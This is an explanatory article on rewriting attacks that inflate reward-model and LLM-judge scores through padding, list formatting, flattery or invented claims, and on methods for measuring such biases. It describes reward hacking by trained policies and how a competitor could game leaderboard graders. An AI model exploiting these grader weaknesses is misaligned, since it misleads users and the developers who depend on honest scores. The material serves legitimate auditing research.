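# Language-model rewriting attacks that inflate reward model scores

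## What is a reward model, and what is a rewriting attack?

A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which stands in for human judgement. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to choose between candidate answers, because training produces too much text for people to grade.

A rewriting attack tries to raise a reward model's score for an answer without making the answer any better. A second language model, the rewriter, edits the answer following an instruction such as "make this longer" or "put the key terms in bold". The attacker doesn't need the reward model's weights, only the ability to submit text and see its score, which researchers call black-box access. When such an edit works reliably, it shows that the reward model gives higher scores for a feature of text that people don't value.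 A language model trained to earn high rewards can learn to exploit the same feature.

### From pairs of answers to a number

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a labeller (a person or another language model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template for later work, labellers ranked between four and nine answers per prompt across about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 such comparisons.

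To turn picks into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the stronger answer usually, though not always, wins. Writing $R(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)}+e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

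Suppose one answer scores 5 and the other 3. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that a labeller would pick the first answer is $1/(1+e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 4 gives about 0.98.

A reward model is usually an ordinary language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into one number. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the optimiser raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

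The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes no predictions, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. An attacker therefore has to compare two answers to the same prompt.

### What developers do with the number

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training, called the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To stop the policy from wandering off into strange text, developers charge it for moving away from its starting point:

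$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact solution to this problem, in which the ideal trained policy produces an answer with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$.

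Under that expression, if a rewriting attack adds 2 to the reward and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of the edited version against the plain one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Halving $\beta$ raises the factor to about 55. Real runs stop well short of the ideal solution, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show how a modest bias in the scores can lead a model to make the edit much more often.

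Best-of-$N$ selection uses the reward model's score without training the language model. The system samples $N$ answers, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes earlier findings that quality first rises with $N$ and then falls. A larger pool contains more good answers, but also more answers that score well for bad reasons. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering training data and automated red-teaming (searching for a model's failures by machine) among the other uses of reward models.

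### Why surface features get into the reward

A reward model learns from pairs of answers, each with a label marking the preferred one. It isn't given a definition of a good answer, so it learns to reward whatever features of the text predict the label.

Some of the features that predict the label are superficial. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted features in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork preference collection, which is the training data of many strong open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, that answer was labelled the winner 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was whether each answer had a list would best fit the list pairs by adding about 0.64 points for a list, because $\sigma(0.64) \approx 0.655$.

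The lists may have deserved to win, because careful answers may come as lists more often. Such correlations make it hard to tell which feature labellers preferred. Suppose labellers like thorough answers, and thorough answers tend to be long. A reward that counts relevant facts and a reward that counts words will then rank nearly every training pair the same way. Pairs that could distinguish the two, such as a short, thorough answer against a long, empty one, are rare in the data. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not fix this. They call a feature spurious if true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. Preference data alone often can't show which features are spurious.

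RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, contains an extreme case. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that in every one of its mathematics pairs, the right solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one gives it under an "# Answer" heading. A scoring rule that checked only for the box would pick the right solution in every pair.

There is evidence that trained reward models exaggerate these cues rather than merely inherit them. Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers in which a rewriter had amplified one feature: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with a strong reward model's choices was +0.36, and the correlation with people's choices was −0.12. The paper describes the features as nearly three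 times more predictive of the models' preferences, which understates the difference because the correlations have opposite signs. However, the human correlations come from 100 pairs per feature, and people notice and dislike a deliberately exaggerated feature more easily than the same feature in ordinary text.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a broader explanation as a hypothesis. They suggest that reducing the many dimensions of human standards to a single reward must lose information, and that easily measured traits such as length or a deferential tone are preserved better than truthfulness.

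### The attack, stated exactly

Let $Q(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Given $x$ and $y$, a rewriting attack looks for a rewrite $y'$ such that

$$R(x,y') > R(x,y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(x,y') \le Q(x,y).$$

Anyone with access to the scores can check the first condition. Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so in practice researchers estimate it using judgments from people or another model, or a verifiable result such as the answer to a sum. The second condition distinguishes an attack from a real improvement. For example, a rewriter that corrects an arithmetic slip raises both $R$ and $Q$, so the rewrite is not an attack.

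The definition also covers only rewrites that raise the score. Wu and colleagues require a reward model's score to barely move in either direction when the wording changes and the meaning doesn't. By their standard, a paraphrase that lowers the score reveals a defect in the reward model, even though it is no use to an attacker.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses "bias" to mean a consistent preference, not a single successful attack. The paper measures this preference on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer, rewritten to differ as nearly as possible in a single attribute. To count as a bias, the version with the attribute must receive the higher reward on average, while the quality check favours the version without it.

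The table shows invented examples of the edits for the prompt "Why should I let bread dough rest after kneading?" No reward model has scored these texts.

| Edit | Answer |
|---|---|
| None (original) | Kneading tightens the gluten. Resting lets it relax, so the dough stretches without springing back. |
| Paraphrase | Gluten tightens up as you knead. Give the dough a rest and it loosens, so you can stretch it and it stays put. |
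| Padding | Resting is an important step in making bread. Kneading tightens the gluten, and tight gluten resists stretching. Resting lets the gluten relax, and once it has relaxed, the dough stretches without springing back, which is why resting is important. |
| Layout | **Kneading:** tightens the gluten. **Resting:** lets it relax. **Result:** the dough stretches without springing back. |
| Tone | What a great question, and you're clearly a thoughtful baker! Kneading tightens the gluten. Resting lets it relax, so the dough stretches without springing back. |
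| False claim | Kneading tightens the gluten. Resting lets it relax, so the dough stretches without springing back. A 2014 baking trial found that 22 minutes is the ideal rest for every flour. |

Paraphrasing, padding, and changes to layout or tone are supposed to leave an answer's quality unchanged. The false claim about a trial lowers quality, because there was no such trial. Researchers have studied both kinds of rewrite. Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems by having a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, make them more verbose, which raised the average length from 171 to 477 words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy studied false claims by having rewriters add hallucinated details to answers about events that never happened.

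The assumption that a rewrite leaves quality unchanged is not always safe. Padding wastes the reader's time, and a list may help someone who is baking. Wu and colleagues concede that even putting an answer in quotation marks could justify a slightly lower score, so they mostly apply the same change to both answers in a pair and test whether the ranking stays the same. Edits that add falsehoods provide clearer evidence, because if the reward rises when a rewriter inserts an invented trial, the increase can't be attributed to taste.

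### Who does the rewriting

A tester rewrites answers to audit a reward model, ideally before anyone trains a policy against it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy do this, using a language model to propose the attributes to try. The tester wants a plain-language description of what the reward model rewards too much, so that its developers can address it.

A competitor would use a rewriting attack to rank higher on a leaderboard. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench are automatic chatbot evaluations that use a language model as the grader. The grading instructions can be public (Lambert's textbook prints the ones for MT-Bench, an early evaluation of this kind), so a developer could tune a rewriter against their own copy of the grader, then run every answer through the rewriter before submission. Such a competitor would not care why an edit works and would have no reason to report it.

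The third case involves no rewriter and no intent to cheat. During training, a policy tries many ways of answering, and the optimiser reinforces whatever scores well, including padding and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model with a penalty on length. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open trivia questions. Neither side effect appeared in runs without the penalty. The score-raising edits that a tester finds by rewriting are therefore a warning about what a policy might learn, although a policy may never discover an edit that a rewriter makes on request.

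### Reward models and LLM judges

The graders behind those leaderboards are LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers. Unlike the reward models described so far, they are not trained on preference pairs for this purpose. The MT-Bench prompt contains instructions to give a short explanation and then a verdict (first answer, second answer, or tie), and to ignore the length and order of the answers.

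The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Lambert's textbook puts LLM judges under "generative reward modeling", while Bharadwaj and colleagues call both judges and reward models "preference models". *RightDiff* (2026) treats generative reward models as a third family, between reward models and LLM judges. Generative reward models are trained for the task, like reward models, but they write out a judgement before giving a preference.

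A reward model gives an attacker more detailed feedback than a judge that returns only a verdict. The reward model returns a number on a continuous scale, so the attacker can see at once when an edit helps a little. With the judge, the attacker sees no change until the verdict flips. A judge also has instructions that its operator can reword. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) ran attacks on four judge models under different prompt templates and found that changing the template could make the same model much easier or harder to fool.

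Neither kind of grader is simply the better one. An off-the-shelf judge needs no preference data, while a reward model with enough data from the right domain can be more accurate and cheaper to run, as *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports an average of 88.6 over seven benchmarks for its best reward model, against 86.0 for a panel of LLM judges. The judges did better on two benchmarks, PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, and the reward model did better on most of the others, which mostly involve subjective tasks. (These are the reward model's own makers reporting.)

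Reward models and judges also have different weaknesses, so an edit that works on one may have no effect on the other. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared both with human choices, the reward models differed most from people on vagueness and jargon, and the judges on vagueness and length.

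## How can one tell that the score rose and the quality did not?

A rewriter told to change one thing about an answer usually changes several. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o make forum answers longer or shorter and told it to change nothing else. One answer began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", with no capital letter and no clear subject. The longer version was also better written, beginning "The control scheme for first-person shooters has seen quite an evolution". ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the original 0.117 and the longer version 0.155.

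Instructions to change tone can have larger unintended effects. In one example from the same paper, a chatbot asked the user to explain what they meant by "task rabbit". Told to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o replaced it with an explanation of the service. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, and most readers would probably also prefer the new reply.

A rise in score may come from the attribute the tester meant to change or from something else the rewriter changed, and either change may have improved the answer. The tester needs evidence that shows which attribute raised the score, and separate evidence about quality that doesn't come from the reward model.

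Comparing the average reward of existing answers that have the attribute with the average for those that lack it can mislead, because attributes are correlated in these answers, as they are in preference data. If the negative film reviews in a collection also have more typos, the comparison counts the effect of the typos as an effect of negativity. Lamparth and colleagues note that language models hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, so long answers are often hedged too. Rewriting is an attempt to separate such attributes by changing only one of them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls the ideal text, with one attribute altered and everything else about its origin held fixed, intractable to generate, and treats a language model's rewrites as approximations.

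### Scoring an attribute twice

Wang and colleagues turn their definition of a bias into two measurements on the same counterfactual pairs. For an attribute $A$, let $y_{A=1}$ be the version of an answer that has it and $y_{A=0}$ the version that doesn't. Averaging over prompts and pairs,

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y_{A=1})-R(x,y_{A=0})\big],\qquad J(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,y_{A=1},y_{A=0})\big].$$

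$R(A)$ is the mean difference in reward. $J(A)$ is a win rate, the average of $J$, which is 1 if an independent LLM judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. $A$ is a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$.

The target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one batch of questions about politics, putting three spaces between words gave $R(A)=0.41$ and $J(A)=0.03$, which meets the definition. Minor spelling errors gave −0.40 and 0.06, which doesn't meet it, because the reward model penalized them as well as the judge.

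Because both quantities are averages, $A$ can count as a bias even when the reward model and the judge agree on every pair. In an invented example with ten pairs, the attribute helps in two, where the judge prefers it and the reward rises by 5. It hurts in the other eight, where the judge rejects it and the reward falls by 0.5. Then $R(A)$ is +0.6 and $J(A)$ is 0.2, so $A$ counts as a bias. Counting the pairs on which the reward model and the judge disagree would catch this error.

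The paper has several safeguards against sloppy rewrites. The rewriters were told to make minimal edits and to leave mistakes, and even harmful content, alone unless the edit required a change. Three models from different providers (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did the rewriting, because the others may not share one model's quirks. Candidate attributes that survived the search were tested with all three rewriters on prompts not used in the search, and then again on a separate test set. To pass the final test, an attribute had to show a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters, after a correction for the number of attributes tested. Ten of 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven had passed the earlier round, though the last round used a stricter threshold as well as new data.

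Wang and colleagues also checked the rewrites. For 16 of the 17 attributes, more than 91% of the rewritten answers contained the intended attribute. The exception was long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas, at 77%. GPT-5-mini rated whether the answers in each pair differed only in the attribute, and gave the great majority of pairs 9 or 10 out of 10. These ratings are only partly reassuring, because GPT-5-mini had written some of the rewrites.

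The formal definition compares two rewrites, but to save money the experiments used the original answer as the version without the attribute, on the grounds that originals rarely had it. That was mostly true, although one attribute (affirming that vigilance shows responsible scepticism) was already present in a third of the originals. The larger problem is that only one text in each pair has passed through a rewriter. If all three rewriters tidy up clumsy sentences despite their instructions, $R(A)$ includes a reward for tidiness, and agreement between the rewriters does not rule this out. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise text for resembling particular language models' writing, so a rewriter's usual style may change the score whatever edit it is making.

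The judge partly offsets this because it should also rate tidier prose higher, which raises $J(A)$ and makes a harmless attribute less likely to be mistaken for a bias. Wang and colleagues still say they can't guarantee that the attribute is completely separated from other changes.

The definition also depends on the judge agreeing with people. If the judge and the reward model both favor a feature that people dislike, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the definition misses the bias. Vagueness may be one such feature, since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges and reward models both diverge from people on it. The definition can also wrongly count a feature as a bias if people like it but the judge prefers replies without it. One of the 17 candidates was a sentence suggesting a mental health professional if the topic causes distress, which the rewriters added to replies about conspiracy theories.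 A judge may rate that sentence as irrelevant or condescending, while some readers would welcome it. Wang and colleagues removed by hand any candidates that didn't seem undesirable to people but kept this one, so its inclusion reflects their opinion as well as the judge's ratings.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues deal with the rewriter's traces by putting them on both sides of the comparison. Suppose an answer $y$ has the attribute. The rewriter removes it, which produces a second text. The rewriter then takes the second text and puts the attribute back, which produces a third. The estimated effect of the attribute is the third text's reward minus the second's:

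$$\delta = R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ means "rewrite $y$ so that it has the attribute" and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ "rewrite it so that it doesn't". The original's reward has dropped out. If the original lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it first and removes it second, and the subtraction runs the other way. RATE, the name of the method, is the average of these differences over many answers.

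To test whether this works, the researchers needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect the reward, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model called FsfairX gave it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected all the spelling without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, kept the correct spelling and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

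Across the full set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages both fell further below zero as the share of misspelled words grew. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

A single rewrite isn't always so misleading. In another test, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. They then selected reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. Comparing the average scores of long and short reviews gave badly wrong estimates. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew.

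The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be equally likely whether it adds or removes the attribute, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the attribute is present. If both assumptions hold, the rewards are bounded, and the answers are a random sample, then the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Reber and colleagues present this theorem only as proof that the method works under some conditions.

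The first assumption is doubtful for length, because shortening an answer can delete facts, and the rewriter that lengthens it again has to add different content. The assumption can also fail for tone when the original has none. One neutral reply asked whether the user wanted their folded clothes all the same size. The second rewrite was supposed to restore the original tone, but it added irritation by asking whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

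Readers can calculate by hand how much difference the second rewrite makes for eight randomly drawn answers from the length experiment, which uses ordinary data, because the paper prints them with their ArmoRM rewards. The paper's full comparisons between single and double rewrites are in charts.

| Comparison | Pairs in which the longer text scores higher | Mean advantage of the longer text |
|---|---|---|
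| Original against one rewrite | 8 of 8 | 0.019 |
| First rewrite against second rewrite | 5 of 8 | 0.002 |

For the answer about shooters, the advantage of the longer text falls from 0.038 to 0.007 because the shortened version at the end of the chain keeps the good grammar. For the positive "task rabbit" reply, the advantage falls from 0.031 to 0.014 because the second rewrite still explains the service. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of ArmoRM's length bias, but they show that most of an apparent effect can come from the rewriter.

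On three public datasets, RATE estimated smaller effects than the comparison of averages did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for positive sentiment. The difference affects the assessment of at least one attempted fix, a reward model that NCSOFT built to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length is smaller than the averages suggest, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. Both rounds of rewriting cost about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

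*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pass-or-fail test that gives some of the same protection. A language model looks at two answers that a reward model has ranked and names a behaviour that might explain the ranking. A rewriter adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it. Any general polish from the rewriter makes the first result easier to get and the second harder. With GPT-4o naming the behaviours and FsfairX as the target, 45.6% of the behaviours passed when added, 43.5% when removed and 35.6% in both directions. So more than a fifth of the behaviours that raised the reward when added failed to lower it when removed.

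The correction is useful to an auditor who wants to identify why the score rose, but not to someone who only wants a higher score and benefits from the whole rise, including the part that comes from repaired spelling. An auditor of rewriting attacks should also look mainly at answers that originally lacked the attribute, since those are what an attacker would edit. Reber and colleagues estimate the effect of adding the attribute to such answers separately and find that it can differ substantially from the effect of removing the attribute where it was already present.

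RATE does not measure quality. A reward model should respond to helpfulness, so a large effect of helpfulness on the score is desirable. To find a bias, a tester still has to check the texts with something other than the target reward model.

### Who or what checks the quality

An attack's measured success rate can depend more on who or what checks the quality than on which attack is used. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried several attacks, including TextFooler, an older one that swaps words for synonyms and keeps whichever version gains the most reward. Against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, TextFooler's success rate was about 20% when people did the checking, 56% when DeepSeek R1 did and 2% when Llama 405B did.

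Some of that spread may come from procedure. The judge models saw each pair in both orders, and their preference counted only if it was the same both times, so a judge whose preference often changes with the order will rarely confirm that an attack succeeded. The human figure rests on 50 samples per method and has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Even so, 56% and 2% can't be treated as the same finding. Bukharin and colleagues add that the same text may fool both the judge and the reward model, in which case the judge understates the attack's success.

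An unreliable judge can also rank two attacks in the wrong order. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules, and the same arithmetic applies to rewriting attacks. Suppose flattery actually succeeds on 40 answers out of 100, and padding on 30. A judge that also overrates flattery detects only 20 of the 40 flattering successes, but 27 of the 30 padded ones. The measured success rates are then 20% for flattery and 27% for padding. A larger sample wouldn't correct the ranking, because the judge makes different errors on the two kinds of text.

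Human graders are the natural standard for quality, but they can miss a convincing falsehood, and they are slow and expensive, so human samples tend to be small. The obvious compromise is to run a cheap check on every output and have people grade a sample, so that the check's errors are at least known.

Another check is semantic similarity, which measures whether the rewrite still means the same as the original. Usually a language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the check measures how close the lists are. This takes little compute and doesn't depend on anyone's taste in prose, but a rewrite can keep the meaning and still be worse. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what accuracy to expect from an updated model. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The padded answer adds a second sentence, beginning "In other words", which repeats that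 the figure should stay at about 70%. The repetition gives the reader more to read and no new information, so if it raises the reward, the increase doesn't reflect better quality.

The rewrite of the answer about shooters also kept roughly the same meaning, but it improved the answer, so some of the extra reward was deserved. A similarity check would pass both rewrites, so the tester couldn't use it to tell which one was an attack. It may also pass an edit that makes a reply much worse by changing a few letters. When told to make one reply negative, GPT-4o changed a list of "popular choices" of vegetables to "unpopular choices", which made the sentence false.

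Starting from good answers reduces the risk of mistaking a real improvement for a successful attack, because there is less to repair in them and a higher score is less likely to be deserved. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), which attacks LLM judges while trying to keep the meaning of each answer fixed, starts with strong answers for this reason.

Using problems with verifiable answers avoids most of these arguments. Fein and colleagues took correct mathematics solutions in short and padded versions, compared each version with an incorrect solution about as long as the short one, and measured how often a reward model scored the correct solution higher. An unbiased reward model should do so equally often for both versions, so any gap between the two rates is an effect of length. The model may still score a padded solution slightly lower, as a reader might, as long as the padding doesn't drop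 a correct solution below an incorrect one.

Checking a solution's final number is a limited test, because correctness is only one part of quality and many prompts have no correct answer. The check won't show that a solution has become tiresome or fawning, and it can't be used on a condolence letter. A tester also has to check the rewritten solution, because padding out a calculation can introduce a mistake.

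### What counts as success

In a hypothetical test, each of ten prompts has an ordinary answer and a better answer that initially gets a higher reward. A rewriter edits the ordinary answers, and eight of them then score higher than before. An independent check shows that three of those eight improved and the other five are no better. Two of those five now outscore the better answer to the same prompt.

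| Criterion | Rewrites that meet it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The reward rises | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| The reward rises and the answer is no better | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| The reward rises, the answer is no better, and it overtakes a better answer | 2 of 10 | 20% |

All three rates describe the same ten edits. The 80% figure isn't really evidence of an attack, since a good editor might reach it by improving the answers. Which of the other two is more useful depends on what the reward model is for. In best-of-$N$ selection only the order of the answers matters, so an edit that raises an answer's reward without moving it above another answer has no effect. In reinforcement learning every rise in reward makes the edited style somewhat more likely, so the 50% figure is more relevant.

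*HARVE* (2026) uses a version of the overtaking test. It pairs a good answer with a "hacked" one and counts how often the reward model scores the good answer higher, with ties counting against the model. Eight open reward models averaged between 67.5% and 84.1%, so the hacked answer won or tied in about one pair in six for the best model and one in three for the worst. To tell how many of those wins the hack caused, a tester also needs the reward from before the edit.

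Other researchers require proof of harm, a much stricter test than showing that the answer is no better than before. *RubricArmor* (2026) studies attacks on a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a verifier checks one at a time, rather than on a reward model. It counts an attack as successful only if the answer earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that the answer contains a particular defect, named by the attacker, that substantially lowers its quality.

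Bukharin and colleagues' standard test counts a success when the target scores one answer higher and the quality check scores the other higher. In some experiments the quality check was a reward model, and they noticed that two similar answers could pass by chance. An edit that makes no real difference still shifts the check's score slightly, and about half of these shifts are downwards. Their strict test therefore requires the attacking answer to score above average on the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the check. TextFooler succeeded on 18.8% of held-out prompts by the standard test and on none by the strict one.

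Success rates also depend on how many rewrites the attacker gets to try. If each rewrite has a 20% chance of success and the rewrites are independent, at least one of ten succeeds with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Ten rewrites of one answer by one model are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a success rate per prompt still isn't directly comparable to a success rate per rewrite.

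### Comparing reward models that use different scales

Raw score gains cannot be compared directly between ArmoRM and FsfairX because the two use different scales. ArmoRM scored the eight originals in the length examples between 0.08 and 0.14, while FsfairX scored the film reviews between about −5 and −8. A gain of 0.04 is large for ArmoRM and negligible for FsfairX, so ranking the two by raw gains would make FsfairX look far more biased about almost everything.

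Reward gaps are hard to compare across reward models. The Bradley–Terry formula in principle gives them a common meaning by turning each gap into a probability, but not all developers train with it. Even those who do train with it use different data, and a model trained on inconsistent labels tends to produce smaller gaps than one trained on clear-cut labels.

The usual remedy is to measure a gain against the spread of rewards that the same model gives to ordinary answers. For one prompt, sample a number of answers, take the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $s_x$ of their rewards, and compute

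$$z(x,y)=\frac{R(x,y)-\mu_x}{s_x}.$$

Suppose two reward models' scores for a prompt have standard deviations of 0.02 and 2. A rewrite that raises the first model's score by 0.02 and the second's by 2 has gained one standard deviation on each. Adding a constant to all of a model's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the standardised score $z$ unchanged. Bukharin and colleagues standardise scores this way for each prompt, using answers from the policy's starting model. Reber and colleagues report Cohen's $d$, which divides an average difference by a standard deviation, for the same reason.

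The result depends on the sampled answers, because if they are nearly identical, $s_x$ is tiny and even a small change in score looks large. Small samples make the result even less reliable. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a detector that computes Cohen's $d$ from one to three pairs per attribute. For sycophancy, with two pairs, it gives −5.82 for a Skywork model and −11.92 for ArmoRM. For repetition, it has only one pair and so no spread to divide by, and it returns infinity for both models. The paper labels the infinities as artefacts and treats the other values as indicating direction only.

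Standardised gains are useful for comparing reward models. To estimate how strongly a training run will push a policy towards padding, a developer needs the raw gain and the run's penalty $\beta$.

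## How does a language model search for rewrites that score higher?

The weakest rewriting attack has a language model rewrite each text once, using the same instruction every time and ignoring the scores. An attacker who can make more queries can generate many rewrites of the same answer and keep the one that scores highest. The attacker can also use each score to decide what to try next.

### One fixed instruction

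Search engines were an early target. They use relevance models to score how well a document answers a query, and a website gains visitors if its pages score higher. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024), Parry, Fröbe and colleagues mainly attacked monoT5, which reads the query and the document inside a fixed template ending in "Relevant:". The document's score is the probability monoT5 gives to "true" as the next word.

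The attack used ChatGPT or Alpaca, a small open model, to rewrite a passage so that it contained words such as "relevant" and "true". In the paper's example, a passage about fleas scores 0.11 for the query "How long do fleas live?" The rewrite "True fleas live a long time. Buy relevant flea remedies here." scores 0.33, although it contains no more information than the original.

The researchers used ranks only to choose the instructions. They wrote five instructions asking for a paraphrase and five asking for a summary sentence to put in front of the passage, and tried them on 1,000 query–passage pairs. For each rewriter, they then chose the most effective instruction of each kind and used those instructions on every passage, regardless of the query.

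Across four sizes of monoT5 and two sets of queries, the rewrites moved passages up by about three places at most and improved the rank in only 44–56% of cases. An edit with no systematic effect would also move many passages up and many down, so those percentages are weak evidence that the rewrites work as an attack. Inserting template words without rewriting anything could have a much larger effect. Adding five copies of "information:" at the start moved passages up by more than 100 places on the smallest monoT5, though that test included passages as low as rank 1,000, which had more room to rise.

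### Keeping the best of several rewrites

Suppose a rewriter produces $k$ paraphrases of an answer, all exactly as good as the original, and the reward model has no consistent preference for any feature of them. Their rewards will still differ, because small changes of wording shift the score a little. Treat the rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. If the attacker keeps the highest, its expected reward is

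$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(R_1,\dots,R_k)\big]=\mu+s\,e_k,\qquad e_k=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,k\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a draw below $z$. Any of the $k$ draws can be the highest, which gives the factor $k$, and the other $k-1$ must all fall below it, which gives $\Phi(z)^{k-1}$.

The original answer and its $k$ paraphrases are all draws from the same distribution, so each of the $k+1$ texts is equally likely to score highest. At least one paraphrase therefore scores higher than the original with probability $k/(k+1)$.

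| Paraphrases tried, $k$ | Expected gain of the best, in standard deviations | Chance that at least one beats the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% |
| 25 | 1.97 | 96% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

An attacker who makes 25 pointless paraphrases and counts any rise as a success will report a success rate of 96%, because the best of $k$ such paraphrases outscores the original with probability $k/(k+1)$. Real paraphrases by one model resemble each other, which reduces the gain. If every pair of rewards has correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so with $\rho=0.5$ the best of 16 gains 1.25 standard deviations instead of 1.77. The chance of a rise stays the same as long as the original is as similar to the paraphrases as they are to one another.

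A reward model normally gives the same text the same reward every time, so the winning paraphrase keeps its high score. But an LLM judge may give the same text a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. If the attacker keeps a paraphrase because of a lucky 8, some of the gain disappears when the judge grades it again. A tester can measure that loss by rescoring the winner.

Even a lasting gain doesn't show that the reward model prefers a particular attribute. To show that flattery raises the reward, a tester who keeps the best of $k$ flattering rewrites also needs the best of $k$ neutral paraphrases, made by the same rewriter and passed through the same filters. With subscript $A$ for the flattering rewrites and 0 for the neutral ones, the expected difference between the two winners is

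$$\Delta_k=(\mu_A-\mu_0)+e_k\,(s_A-s_0).$$

In an invented example, the scores of neutral paraphrases have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the best of 16 flattering rewrites beats the original by 5 points on average. The best of 16 neutral paraphrases would beat the original by about 3.5 points, so only about 1.5 points are due to flattery.

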